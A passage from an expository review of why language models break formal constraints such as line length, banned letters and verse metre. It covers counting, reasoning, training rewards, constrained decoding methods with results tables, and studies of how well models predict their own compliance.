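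To keep lines to a consistent length, a model has to add up the lengths of the tokens since the last break, compare the total with the length of earlier lines, and work out whether the next word will fit. Gurnee and colleagues found each of these quantities inside the model. It first estimates the line's length by multiplying the number of tokens by roughly four, the average token length in characters, with a correction for long or short tokens. Before that correction, eleven tokens would suggest about 44 characters. In one example, the line had reached 42 characters and the next word was "aluminum". When the researchers replaced the model's internal count with a different one, they changed whether it broke the line there.

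The model's character count is approximate, with a typical error of five characters early in processing. If such errors followed a normal distribution, the count would be exactly right only about 8 per cent of the time, although later processing may make it more accurate. A rough count is usually good enough for deciding where to break a line, because most words either fit easily or clearly don't, but it is too imprecise for a rule that demands exactly 50 characters.

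The study also shows that a model can learn the lengths of its tokens from text alone. Wrapped text is common in training data, and counting characters helps a model predict where its lines end. Counting syllables helps much less in predicting prose. Practice may matter more than model size, since *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up, reports that size alone doesn't determine how well a model places line breaks.

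Some counting errors look more like a habit in answering than a slip in counting. A noisy tally should produce near misses on both sides of the target, but in one test in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters answered "12" for 85 per cent of lists with 11 items. It favoured even numbers for other odd totals too. Every model in the paper counted items made of random strings more accurately than the comparison items, even though the random strings took about four times as many tokens, which is further evidence against a simple token explanation.

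### Does longer reasoning remove the failures?

In Senthil Kumar's experiment, turning on reasoning slightly lowered the strict pass rate of Qwen3 models, by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points, but 10 to 20 per cent of prompts changed from pass to fail or the reverse. The experiment is a good test of reasoning because each model used the same weights in both modes. Reasoning should have reduced all the failures described so far, since it gives a model room to spell out words, draft lines and write down counts.

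Reasoning raised the pass rate by 5.3 points for a group of five rule types that includes word counts and letter frequencies. It lowered the rate by 8.5 points for a group of nine that includes bans on commas, all-lowercase text and a fixed closing phrase. Senthil Kumar formed these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the split in that family is weak evidence. He then applied the same groups to four of Tencent's Hunyuan models. With reasoning, all four gained 11 to 20 points on the first group and lost 5 to 10 on the second.

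Longer answers explain much of the loss, because they give a model more chances to use a comma. Among pairs of answers with similar lengths, the loss was only about two points. Even so, the failures in the second group are hard to explain by tokens, planning or counting. A model can avoid commas without knowing how words sound or keeping a count, and it can add a fixed closing phrase to almost any text. These models also followed the same rules when they answered directly.

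A more likely cause is that models lose track of the rule. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) found that models followed fewer rules as their reasoning grew longer, and suggests that this happens because the extra text separates the request from the answer. Repeating the rule at the end of the reasoning improved compliance but modestly reduced problem-solving accuracy. Since the reminder added no new information, the models must already have been able to follow at least some of the rules they had been breaking. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) also examines how a model's attention moves away from the rules as it reasons.

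### What training rewards

Training could cause several of these failures. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that learning to predict the next word puts little pressure on a model to plan. During this training, the model always receives the correct preceding text, even when it would have written something else. If it fails to predict "an" before "accountant", the text still contains "an", so the model never has to continue from its own mistake.

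Later training may not cover the rules at all. Glaser examined a public set of more than 800,000 lines of training data for a poetry-writing assistant. The data includes tasks for haiku, rhymes and metaphors, but none for metre.

Training can reward violations when a person or another model scores the text. In *Shaer*, for example, the three judges of the Arabic poems preferred a model that usually missed the metre to one that usually kept it, so training on their scores would probably have made the metre worse.

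If rewards are the cause, exact grading should reduce violations without any change to the tokenizer or the way the model writes. The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. Glaser describes HaikuHermes, a small model whose developer rewarded lines of five and seven syllables, and reports that it is less likely to miscount. He doubts the method would work for verse forms in general, because it depends on plentiful haiku data. By contrast, *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* found that training which favours longer reasoning can make models worse at following instructions.

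Liao and Shi trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,200 examples that used phonetic spelling, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations. The model improved at judging rhymes, counting syllables and giving pronunciations, and lost about one point on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. But training on phonetic spelling supplies both missing information and practice, so the improvement doesn't show which the model had lacked. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of a model in the same way, except that the grader would check form exactly for only one of them. If both copies broke the rules equally often, that would be evidence against the reward explanation.

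### Which failures bear on reliability?

Wrong rhymes and misplaced stresses are the errors most likely to come from missing information about pronunciation. They are weak evidence of how a model will do at other work, since a model that treats "cough" and "tough" as rhymes is no more likely to misread a contract. Couplets whose second line can't reach a suitable rhyme probably reflect weak planning, though no one has measured how many bad rhymes arise this way. Near misses on length are consistent with the model keeping only a rough count, which matters for other tasks that need exact quantities.

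The stray comma and the missing closing phrase are different, and can reasonably be called "lack of care" if that means only that a model fails to use information and methods it has. Many broken lipograms are probably failures of the same kind. GPT-4, a 2023 model, spelled texts out correctly in 90 per cent of Hou and colleagues' keystroke logs, so a stronger model that leaves "the" in a poem meant to avoid the letter "e" can probably spell the word.

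Only failures in which a model loses track of a rule bear directly on general reliability, because the same lapse could affect any instruction. A model that loses track of a ban on commas may do the same with an instruction to leave clients' names out of a summary.

A single violation rarely shows why a model broke a rule, but researchers can narrow down the cause by repeating the test with one kind of help at a time. They can supply the pronunciations, allow a draft, have the model write out its count, or repeat the rule before the answer. If repeating the rule is enough to prevent the violation, the most likely cause is lack of care. The result may hold only for the effort setting tested, since o4-mini failed at low effort to restore some texts that it could restore at high effort.

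## What does forcing compliance during generation show?

The program that kept the letter "e" out of the rewritten *Great Gatsby* used constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break a rule. The effect on the writing is more informative than the pass rate, because blocking harms the writing most where the model would otherwise have broken the rule.

### Blocking one token at a time

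At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again. It then draws a token and moves on to the next position. If *p* is the model's probability for a token, given the text so far, the program draws from

*q*(token) = *p*(token) / *Z* if the token is allowed, and 0 if it is not

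where *Z* is the total probability of the allowed tokens at that step.

The usual target is different. It is the model's own distribution over whole texts, restricted to the valid ones:

target(text) = *p*(text) / *P* if the text is valid, and 0 if it is not

Here *P* is the model's total probability for all valid texts, which is its chance of complying unaided. *AdapTrack* (2025) states formally that this target preserves the ratio between the probabilities of any two valid texts. If one valid poem was twice as likely as another before the rule was applied, it is still twice as likely afterward.

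Blocking tokens changes these ratios. Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024), in *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, show why with a model that writes AA, AB, BA and BB equally often, and a rule against AA. The target gives each of the other three texts a probability of one third. Blocking doesn't affect the first letter, so half the texts still begin with A and must continue with B. AB therefore has a probability of one half, and BA and BB have one quarter each.

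The distortion can be far larger. Suppose the model writes B after A with a probability of only 0.0001. Under the target, about one text in 10,000 would then be AB, but blocking still produces AB half the time, because the program chooses A without accounting for the fact that the rule forbids nearly everything the model would write next.

Sentences can run into the same trap. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, use a rule that no word may exceed five letters. The fragment "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" has not yet broken the rule, but almost nothing sensible can follow it. *Z* is very small at that point, so a program can detect the dead end, but ordinary blocking continues anyway.

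Blocking also does not always guarantee a valid text. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, explain that the usual systems allow a token if it could lead to a valid text of any length, even one longer than the token limit. A model writing JSON can therefore keep opening legal brackets until it runs out of tokens. In their test with a 128-token limit, nearly 5 per cent of JSON outputs were invalid under blocking. Commercial services, including OpenAI's, use this kind of decoding.

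A filter can apply a ban on "e" to every token, but rules about verse are harder to apply because a token may be only a fragment of a word, with no definite syllable count or stress pattern. Roush and colleagues built filters for syllables, metre and rhyme that treat each token as a complete word. They report that many of these filters severely limit a model's ability to write rare words, which it has to build from several tokens.

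### Discarding whole texts

Rejection sampling avoids the distortion because it leaves generation unconstrained. The model writes a complete text, a verifier checks it, and the program discards failures until a text passes. The accepted texts follow the target distribution exactly.

The drawback is cost. If each token has a probability *e* of breaking the rule, a text of *d* tokens is valid with probability (1 − *e*)ᵈ, so the average number of attempts is

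1 / (1 − *e*)ᵈ

With a 2 per cent chance of error per token, a valid text of 200 tokens takes about 57 attempts. At 5 per cent, it takes about 28,500. If errors cluster, it takes fewer attempts. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that there is no guarantee of how many samples the program must reject, and that the problem is worst when the rule requires a pattern the model rarely produces.

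A refinement called ASAp records each failed text and removes its probability, so the model cannot generate it again. This works well when a few errors account for most failures, but a banned vowel can slip in in far too many ways for the program to find them one by one.

Melcer and colleagues propose a compromise that goes back only part of the way through the text. After a violation, their program removes the failed text's probability, as ASAp does, and recalculates the probability of each token already written. It then goes through the tokens in order. If a token's probability has risen or stayed the same, the program keeps it. If the probability has fallen, the program keeps the token with a probability equal to the new value divided by the old one. At the first token it drops, it draws a replacement and lets the model continue from there.

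In the two-letter example, removing AA lowers the chance of starting with A from one half to one third. So when the model writes AA, the program keeps the first A two times in three and otherwise replaces it with B. Over many texts, this produces AB 42 per cent of the time, compared with the target of 33 per cent and the 50 per cent that blocking produces.

### The lipogram experiment

Melcer and colleagues tested the four methods on Mistral 7B, a small, older open model. They combined five tasks, such as describing elephants or explaining how to tie a tie, with a ban on each of the five vowels, for a total of 25 prompts and 100 texts of up to 200 tokens. Human raters scored each text's quality from 1 to 5, regardless of whether it followed the rule. They also scored how well it followed the rule's intent from 1 to 3, and a text automatically received a 1 if it contained the banned letter.

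| Method | Quality (1–5) | Intent of the rule (1–3) | Model calls per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 4.68 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Token blocking | 3.56 | 2.32 | 1.0 |
| Partial backtracking | 4.52 | 2.84 | 4.2 |
| ASAp | 1.72 | 2.36 | 321 |

Without enforcement, every text got the lowest score for intent. Blocking kept the letters out, but often by causing misspellings. When told to explain how to tie a tie without an "i", the model wrote "necktube" for "necktie" and "unches" for "inches". It had presumably started to write "necktie", but with "tie" blocked after "neck", the program could only choose from what was left. Without "o", "anchored" became "anchered". In a history of artificial intelligence without "a", Cyrillic letters appeared among the Latin ones. A simple letter search passes all of these, as it does "youngr" in the early attempts at *Gatsby*.

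ASAp usually reached its limit of 2,000 model calls after a few words. For example, its entire history of artificial intelligence was "History of Intelligence". Its low quality score reflects this limit, since ASAp would eventually reach the target distribution with enough calls.

Four AI researchers each rated 25 texts without knowing which method had produced them. Each text had only one rater, and each average in the table comes from 25 ratings. If the spreads that Melcer and colleagues report are standard deviations, the quality gap between blocking and backtracking is a little over twice its standard error, while the gap between backtracking and no enforcement is well within chance. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that blocking lowered quality, but the ratings don't rule out that backtracking did too.

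Melcer and colleagues found a similar result in a larger test on programming, in which they stopped code models from using names that don't exist. On the tasks where the methods produced different programs, 21.4 per cent of the larger model's solutions worked without enforcement, 22.1 per cent with blocking and 25.9 per cent with backtracking. Blocking removed many of the bad names but left most of the programs broken, probably because the mistake had begun before the name.

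### Enforcing Sanskrit metre

Metre allows a fuller comparison between enforcing a rule and training a model to follow it. In *Chandomitra*, Jagadeeshan, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) had models turn English sentences into Sanskrit verse in the anushtubh metre, which has four quarters of eight syllables. In each quarter, the fifth syllable must be light and the sixth heavy. The seventh must be heavy in odd quarters and light in even ones. They used 9,727 verses of the *Ramayana* with English translations and kept 1,421 of them for testing.

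Jagadeeshan and colleagues' decoder takes the model's 25 most likely tokens at each step, works out the syllable weights each would produce, and blocks the tokens that don't fit the pattern. If none fits, it looks further down the list. To score how closely the Sanskrit matched the English in meaning, they compared numerical representations of the two. The scores correlated fairly well with human judgements (0.66).

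| Model | Trained on the verses | Metre enforced | Correct metre (%) | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB 1.3B | No | No | 0.0 | 79.3 |
| NLLB 1.3B | No | Yes | 92.6 | 65.0 |
| NLLB 1.3B | Yes | No | 1.7 | 68.3 |
| NLLB 1.3B | Yes | Yes | 99.9 | 64.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | No | 44.5 | 66.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Yes | 40.6 | 61.2 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | Yes | No | 52.5 | 68.1 |
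| Phi-4 14B | Yes | No | 57.4 | 67.3 |
| GPT-4o, one example | No | No | 31.2 | 56.4 |

NLLB is a translation model and cannot take instructions about metre. With the decoder attached, it still produced correct verse 92.6 per cent of the time, so all of that compliance came from the decoder.

Enforcement lowered NLLB's similarity score by 14 points before training and by about 3 points after it. Training hardly taught the model the metre, but it moved the output from literal prose towards the style of the *Ramayana*. Most of the loss in meaning had therefore already happened before enforcement was applied. Some loss is probably unavoidable in any verse translation.

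Three Sanskrit scholars read a sample of 40 items and preferred the trained Mistral Nemo to NLLB with training and enforcement. They gave Mistral Nemo 3.8 out of 5 for meaning and 3.9 for poetic quality, and gave NLLB 2.1 and 2.2. NLLB also did worse on a score that combined metre with grammar (0.65 against 0.73), because its verses scanned but were often ungrammatical. Mistral Nemo is about nine times the size of NLLB, so enforcement can't account for the whole gap.

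Llama allows a fairer comparison because the same trained model appears with and without enforcement. Enforcement made even its metre slightly worse. The decoder did not allow the English that Llama tended to write before the verse, and it could check only one token at a time, although some Sanskrit characters take two. GPT-4o's score also fell when the prompt described the decoding procedure.

The 99.9 per cent figure may be too high, because Jagadeeshan and colleagues used the same program, skrutable, to find syllables during decoding and to check the finished verses. If skrutable gets a word's syllables wrong, the decoder will fit the line to that error and the final check will miss it.

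Many of the verses GPT-4o wrote unaided nearly met the constraints. Twenty-seven per cent were one or two syllables too long or too short, and 328 of those 390 were off by exactly one. Another 22 per cent had the right length but the wrong pattern.

### From finite-state sonnets to models that steer models

Forcing compliance during generation predates the models in these tests. *Generating Topical Poetry* (Ghazvininejad, Shi and colleagues, 2016) describes Hafez, a program that wrote sonnets using a finite-state acceptor. This is a network of states, each recording a position such as "line 2, three syllables so far". From that state, a word like "table" leads to the state for five syllables. The network contains a path for every sequence of words that fits the metre and the chosen rhymes.

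Every path meets the formal rules of a sonnet. One such network had 10²²⁹ paths, and a line from one chosen at random reads "Of pocket solace ammunition grammar". Hafez therefore used a neural network trained on song lyrics to search for a fluent path. It wrote each sonnet backwards, starting from the last rhyme, because a forward search would reach the end of a line with only 50 candidates, and probably none of them would lead naturally into the rhyme word. *Shall I Compare Thee to a Machine-Written Sonnet?* (2018) also builds its lines backwards from the rhymes.

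To guarantee correct metre, Hafez gave up every word whose stress depends on context, including "to", "it", "in" and "is". Otherwise, a reader could have stressed a line differently from the program.

Hopkins and Kiela (2017), in *Automatically Generating Rhythmic Verse with Neural Networks*, let a neural network write freely and checked the whole line after each word. The program deleted any word that spoiled the metre and returned the network to its earlier state. A threshold set how strict the check was, so a user could trade form against content. Fifty lines contained 23 errors with the check and 68 without it.

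Research then turned to models that learn the form themselves. *Deep-speare* (2018) reports the surprising result that a plain language model trained on sonnets learned their metre as well as human poets do, and recommends working on readability instead. According to *PoeLM* (2022), all the neural systems of the time that could control both syllable count and rhyme needed a collection of poetry to learn from. With enough data, training alone can work well. *Shaer* produces the requested variant of an Arabic metre in 91.75 per cent of poems. Some verse, such as modern Korean poetry, has no template to enforce. Its rhythm comes from line breaks and the cadence of meaning, so *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* guides models with hints about style instead.

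Other researchers tried to enforce a rule without committing to early words. In *BERTian Poetics*, Akiki and Potthast (2021) used a model that fills gaps anywhere in a text. Their program fixes the length, blocks tokens containing a banned letter and then repeatedly resamples words in any position, so an earlier word can change to fit a later one. They compare the procedure to the Oulipo's constraints.

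Many recent methods use sequential Monte Carlo, which generates several drafts at once. After each token, the program multiplies a draft's weight by *Z*, and from time to time it drops low-weight drafts and copies high-weight ones. This corrects the skew in the two-letter example. Blocking produces AB half the time and BA and BB a quarter of the time each, but AB has a weight of one half while BA and BB have a weight of 1, so all three end up equally likely. With few drafts, the correction is only approximate.

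Computing *Z* exactly means checking every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000, which is slow if each check involves scanning a line. Lipkin and colleagues instead draw one token and check only that one, discarding it and drawing again if it fails. They also show how to estimate *Z* from the failures. Their method runs faster when more of the tokens it draws from the model are valid.

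Dang and colleagues add look-ahead. Their program works backwards from the end of the token budget to find which states can still reach a valid ending, and blocks every token that leads to any other state. All outputs in their JSON test were valid, and generation was only about 10 per cent slower than without enforcement. A second version also estimates how likely the model is to reach a valid ending, but takes three to ten times the normal running time. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) applies a similar calculation to models that predict all the words of a text in parallel. The method samples exactly from the model's predictions at a given step, restricted to valid texts.

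Each new rule needs its own program. In *Self-Steering Language Models*, Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write the program from the request. The program then steers many copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a model small enough to run on a phone. If the fourth word of a sentence must be "Glasgow", the program inserts the word and weights each draft by how likely Llama was to write "Glasgow" there. It therefore keeps "The students at Glasgow" and drops "The big brown Glasgow".

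They tested the system on sentence tasks from COLLIE. GPT-4o mini scored all the outputs for coherence, including those that broke the rules.

| System | Tasks passed (%) | Coherence (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B alone | 4 | 9.0 |
| GPT-4o alone | 24 | 9.1 |
| Llama steered by GPT-4o's programs | 81 | 5.7 |
| o1, a reasoning model, alone | 95 | 7.7 |

GPT-4o could describe the rules precisely enough for a program to enforce them, but usually broke them when it wrote the sentences itself. It succeeded 1 per cent of the time at writing a poem of eight lines with eight words each, while Llama succeeded in seven of ten runs when GPT-4o's programs enforced the rules. The programs also had faults. One correctly held a sentence to 102 characters but then forced a punctuation mark onto the end, making it 103.

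The sentences o1 wrote also scored lower for coherence than GPT-4o's, even though none of its tokens were blocked. So some of the loss of coherence comes from the rules themselves, which make natural sentences hard to find, rather than from blocking tokens.

### What enforcement can measure

When compliance is forced during generation, the pass rate measures the model, decoder and verifier together. Llama's pass rate rose from 4 to 81 per cent without any change to the model. If a test report left out the decoder, readers would credit the model with a skill it lacks. Testers can easily leave it out by accident when a commercial service hides the blocking.

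The probabilities that blocking removes can be used to estimate *P*, the chance that the model would have complied unaided. A program multiplies the values of *Z* along each text it writes, then averages the products over many texts. In the two-letter example, AB has a product of one half and appears half the time, while BA and BB each have a product of 1, so the average is three quarters, which equals *P*. A researcher could use this method to estimate a success rate of one in a million without making a million attempts, though the estimate is unreliable if a few rare texts dominate the average.

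Figures from Roush and colleagues allow a rough version of this calculation. They measured the perplexity of the 2019 model GPT-2 on books written without the letter "e". Perplexity falls as a model gives the actual words more probability. Filtering out tokens with an "e" lowered it from 237.4 to 211.5, which they present as an improvement. But filtering was bound to lower it, because the books contain no such tokens and removing them can only raise the probability of the rest. The ratio of the two figures, 0.89, is the average *Z* (a geometric mean), so GPT-2 was putting about 11 per cent of its probability on forbidden tokens.

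After five rounds of training on similar books, the share was 0.3 per cent. If these shares held in the model's own text, rejection sampling would need about ten billion attempts to produce 200 tokens before training, and about two after it. The filter brings violations to zero in both cases, so the pass rate is the same before and after training.

Loss of quality is a cruder measure of the same distance, and it depends on how the constraint is enforced. Blocking lowered Mistral's score by more than a point on the five-point scale, while backtracking lowered it by only 0.16 with the same model and prompts. So most of the loss under blocking came from committing to words too early, not from a shortage of good valid texts. The drop in quality when "e" was banned from *Gatsby* may likewise overstate how poorly those models could write without the letter.

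Mistral broke the rule in every text it wrote unaided, but with backtracking it wrote lipograms that raters liked almost as much as its ordinary prose. The backtracking program detected each violation as it happened and let the model choose again, whereas a feedback loop returns a finished draft with comments. The program never suggested a word, so Mistral was able to produce the words it needed, which is evidence against a lack of vocabulary as the reason for its failures.

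## Do models know how likely they are to comply?

Mistral 7B almost never managed to avoid a banned letter unaided, so a good forecast of its success would have been close to zero. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have asked models to predict their own success at following rules about metre, banned letters or length, and then compared those predictions with a verifier's results. The closest study tested small models on everyday instructions and found that their confidence barely indicated whether an answer followed the instruction. In programming, where the evidence is much better, models succeed far less often than they predict.

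### How researchers obtain a confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model. *ECUAS$_n$* (2026) includes a prompt asking the model to answer a question and give the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that its answer is correct. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, report near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether or not they are right.

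Researchers who can see a model's token probabilities can use those instead of its stated confidence. In a multiple-choice test the answer is a single letter, so the probability of the token "B" can serve as its confidence in B. The two measures can differ widely. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that on MMLU-Pro, a test with ten choices per question, stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above the token probabilities and 60 to 78 points above the share of correct answers.

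Token probabilities are a poor measure of a model's confidence that its poem follows the rules. A poem of 50 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a total probability of about one in a quadrillion, mostly because the model could have written so many other poems. Averaging over the tokens removes the effect of length, but the result still measures how predictable the wording is. In the frog poem, "the pool" is more natural English than "a pool", so the version with "the pool" would probably get the higher confidence even though it breaks the letter rule.

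A researcher can also show the model its answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and use the probability of the token "True" as the model's confidence. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of several spellings of "True" and "False", such as versions in capitals. Another method, which doesn't require asking the model about its answer, is to sample several answers and measure how often they agree. If a model gives the same answer in 18 of 20 attempts, its confidence in that answer is 90 per cent. But twenty haiku will all differ, so for verse the researcher must first decide what counts as agreement.

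The meaning of a model's stated probability of compliance depends on when the model gives it. Before writing, the model is forecasting how often it succeeds at a request, and even a perfect forecast may be 60 per cent. The finished poem either complies or doesn't, so a model that checked every letter and syllable correctly could answer 0 or 100 per cent. A researcher can also give the poem to the same model in a new conversation, without its earlier working.

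A reasoning model asked to estimate its compliance before writing a haiku could draft the haiku in its hidden reasoning first, so the estimate may not come before the writing. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, turned reasoning off for short programming tasks because a model could otherwise solve the whole task in its hidden reasoning before giving its estimate.

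### Calibration error, Brier score and discrimination

Let *c*ᵢ be a model's confidence in text *i*, and let *o*ᵢ be 1 if the text passes and 0 if it fails. To measure calibration error, researchers usually sort the *N* texts into ten bands of confidence and compare the average confidence in each band with the share of texts that pass:

calibration error = Σ_b (*n*_b/*N*) |pass rate_b − average confidence_b|

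where *n*_b is the number of texts in band *b*. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (*c*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

A score of zero is perfect on both. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to texts that pass than to texts that fail. AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen passing text has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

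Suppose a model writes 100 sonnets, 50 from a plain prompt and 50 from a prompt that also bans the letter "e". It passes on 45 of the plain sonnets and 15 of the others, or 60 in all. The table compares four ways the model might state its confidence.

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% for every sonnet | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 60% for every sonnet | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
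| 95% for plain sonnets, 85% for the others | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| 90% for plain sonnets, 30% for the others | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |

With a constant forecast of 95 per cent, each of the 60 passes contributes 0.05² and each of the 40 failures 0.95², for an average of 0.36. With a constant forecast of 60 per cent, the average is 0.24. The second forecast is perfectly calibrated, but neither distinguishes sonnets that pass from those that fail, so neither helps a user decide which ones to check.

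Even the last forecast reflects only which prompt is harder. The model's confidence is identical for all 50 sonnets written to the same prompt, so its AUROC within that group is 0.5.

Brier scores also depend on how hard the task is. A constant forecast equal to the pass rate *p* scores *p*(1 − *p*). In Vasileva's eight-rule probes, where 5.7 per cent of responses followed every rule, that score would be 0.05. A model could therefore get an excellent Brier score on hard probes by always forecasting a low chance of success, so researchers should compare its score with that of the constant forecast.

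### The nearest direct test

In *Do LLMs estimate uncertainty well in instruction-following?*, Heo, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested four small open models on instructions from IFEval. They compared six measures of confidence: a stated score, two versions of the True/False method, and three calculations from token probabilities. They also trained a simple classifier to predict compliance from a model's internal activity.

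Answers that break an instruction may also be longer or worse in other ways, and low confidence might reflect those differences. Heo and colleagues therefore built two sets of test data, one with prepared answers that let them control for such differences and one with the models' own answers. They report an AUROC of 0.43 to 0.53 for the existing methods, which is about chance, although their tables include values as high as 0.61 for the probability of the whole answer. The methods had particular trouble with subtle violations. The classifier did somewhat better, so the models' internal activity held some information about compliance that the other methods missed, but it was also inadequate in more complex cases.

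The result for stated confidence is weaker than it looks, because the prompt asked for an overall score from 0 to 9 for a chatbot's output. A model could reasonably give 8 to a good email that lacks its required closing phrase. AUROC also ignores the level of confidence, so the study can't show whether the models were overconfident about following instructions. A model that gave 99 per cent confidence for every pass and 98 per cent for every failure would get a perfect AUROC.

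*LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) asked 26 models for texts of 16 to 8,192 words. The word counts the models reported for their own texts were closer to the requested length than the real counts were. This suggests one reason why a model might not notice its failures. If it repeats the target as its count, it can't tell from that count that the text is too short. However, the study didn't ask the models for probabilities, so a model might report a wrong count and still doubt it.

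### Predictions before the attempt

Models are poor at predicting simple properties of their own answers. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked small open models to estimate the length of an answer before writing it. For models without instruction training, the estimates had almost no correlation with the real lengths, and most of the instruction-trained models did only slightly better. Classifiers using the models' internal activity at the end of the prompt predicted the lengths much more accurately.

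The information may therefore exist inside a model without affecting its stated estimate. The model may also not use it when writing. *How Much is Left?* (2026) predicts the remaining length of an answer from a model's internal activity, but notes that its results don't show that the model uses this information.

Programming offers better evidence, because tests can show whether the code works. Barkan and colleagues asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. All were overconfident, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except in the Claude family.

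Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 longer tasks and asked for estimates before and after the work. A separate copy of the model made the later estimate after reading the finished code.

| Model | Actual success (%) | Success predicted afterwards (%) | AUROC before | AUROC afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 | 73 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
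| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 77 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 61 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Discrimination was slightly worse after the work than before it, although the reviewing copy had more information. With 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code makes the reviewing copy more confident. In one case, the estimate beforehand was 45 per cent and came with a correct account of the main risk. The reviewing copy's estimate after reading the code was 82 per cent, but the code failed. A fluent poem might have the same effect, although a model that rereads a poem has every letter it needs to check it, whereas the reviewing copies could not run the code.

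Telling the reviewing copy to look for bugs reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30. But it lowered confidence about equally for good and bad code, so the model was no better at telling them apart. An ordinary statistical correction of the original estimates reduced the error to 0.01.

Overconfidence may also grow as tasks get harder. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success at command-line tasks before they began. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 points on one benchmark and 15 on a harder one, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38 and 41. The models lowered their predictions for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell. If the same happens with constraints, overconfidence should increase with the number of rules in a prompt.

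### Does confidence match what models write and do?

A user seldom asks for a percentage, and has to judge a model's confidence from its wording. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, tested whether wording matches a model's own consistency, with 16 models and ten sets of questions, mostly about facts, mathematics and reasoning. A language model scored how decisively each claim was worded, from 0 to 1. Liu and colleagues then drew 20 more answers to the same question and measured the share that agreed with the claim. An answer's score is

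1 − average of |decisiveness − agreement|

and the average over answers gives equal weight to every level of agreement. On this scale, a model that sounds certain about everything scores 0.5.

Without special instructions, the models' averages ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Choosing the best of several simple prompts for each set of questions raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62. Prompts that described the model as good at judging its own uncertainty and gave examples of hedged wording worked better. On one set of trivia questions, they raised GPT-4o mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75.

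A model can be wrong and still get a perfect score, as long as it gives the same answer all 21 times and sounds certain each time. Liu and colleagues found only weak to moderate links between this measure and ordinary calibration.

Confidence is also of little use if a model ignores it. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can be well calibrated and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never changes what it writes. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this with a framework called RiskEval. A model gets 1 point for a correct answer, loses λ points for a wrong one and gets nothing if it abstains. With confidence *c*, its expected score for answering is *c* − (1 − *c*)λ, so it should answer only if

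*c* ≥ λ/(1 + λ)

The threshold is 50 per cent for a penalty of 1, 91 per cent for a penalty of 10 and 99 per cent for a penalty of 100.

Ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose to 100. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues conclude that models' confidence often reflects when they may be wrong, but the models fail to act on it.

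Their results on Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of their three tests, support only the second half of that conclusion. Calibration errors on that test ranged from 0.47 to 0.85. For penalties of 10 or more, Wang and colleagues calculated what each model would have scored if a program had applied the threshold to its stated confidence. Every score improved, but all ten stayed below zero, so each model would have done better by abstaining every time. Confidence was more useful on GPQA Diamond, a science test, where Gemini 3 Flash's calibration error was only 0.06.

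Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of programming contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure, and found the decisions roughly rational given the models' stated confidence. This is compatible with the RiskEval findings, though the two seem opposed. With equal stakes, a contract is worth accepting if the chance of success is above 50 per cent, so an overconfident model should accept most of them, and the models in RiskEval also mostly followed the rule at penalties up to 5. The contract experiment also told models how their earlier attempts had turned out. Some, notably the Claude Sonnet models, then declined more contracts and earned more, so experience of failure may affect a model's choices more than a penalty announced in the prompt.

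Neither MetaFaith nor RiskEval included verse, letter rules or length rules. Wang and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to creative writing, where people can disagree about what counts as correct. A verifier removes most of that difficulty for a poem's form.

### What checkable constraints add

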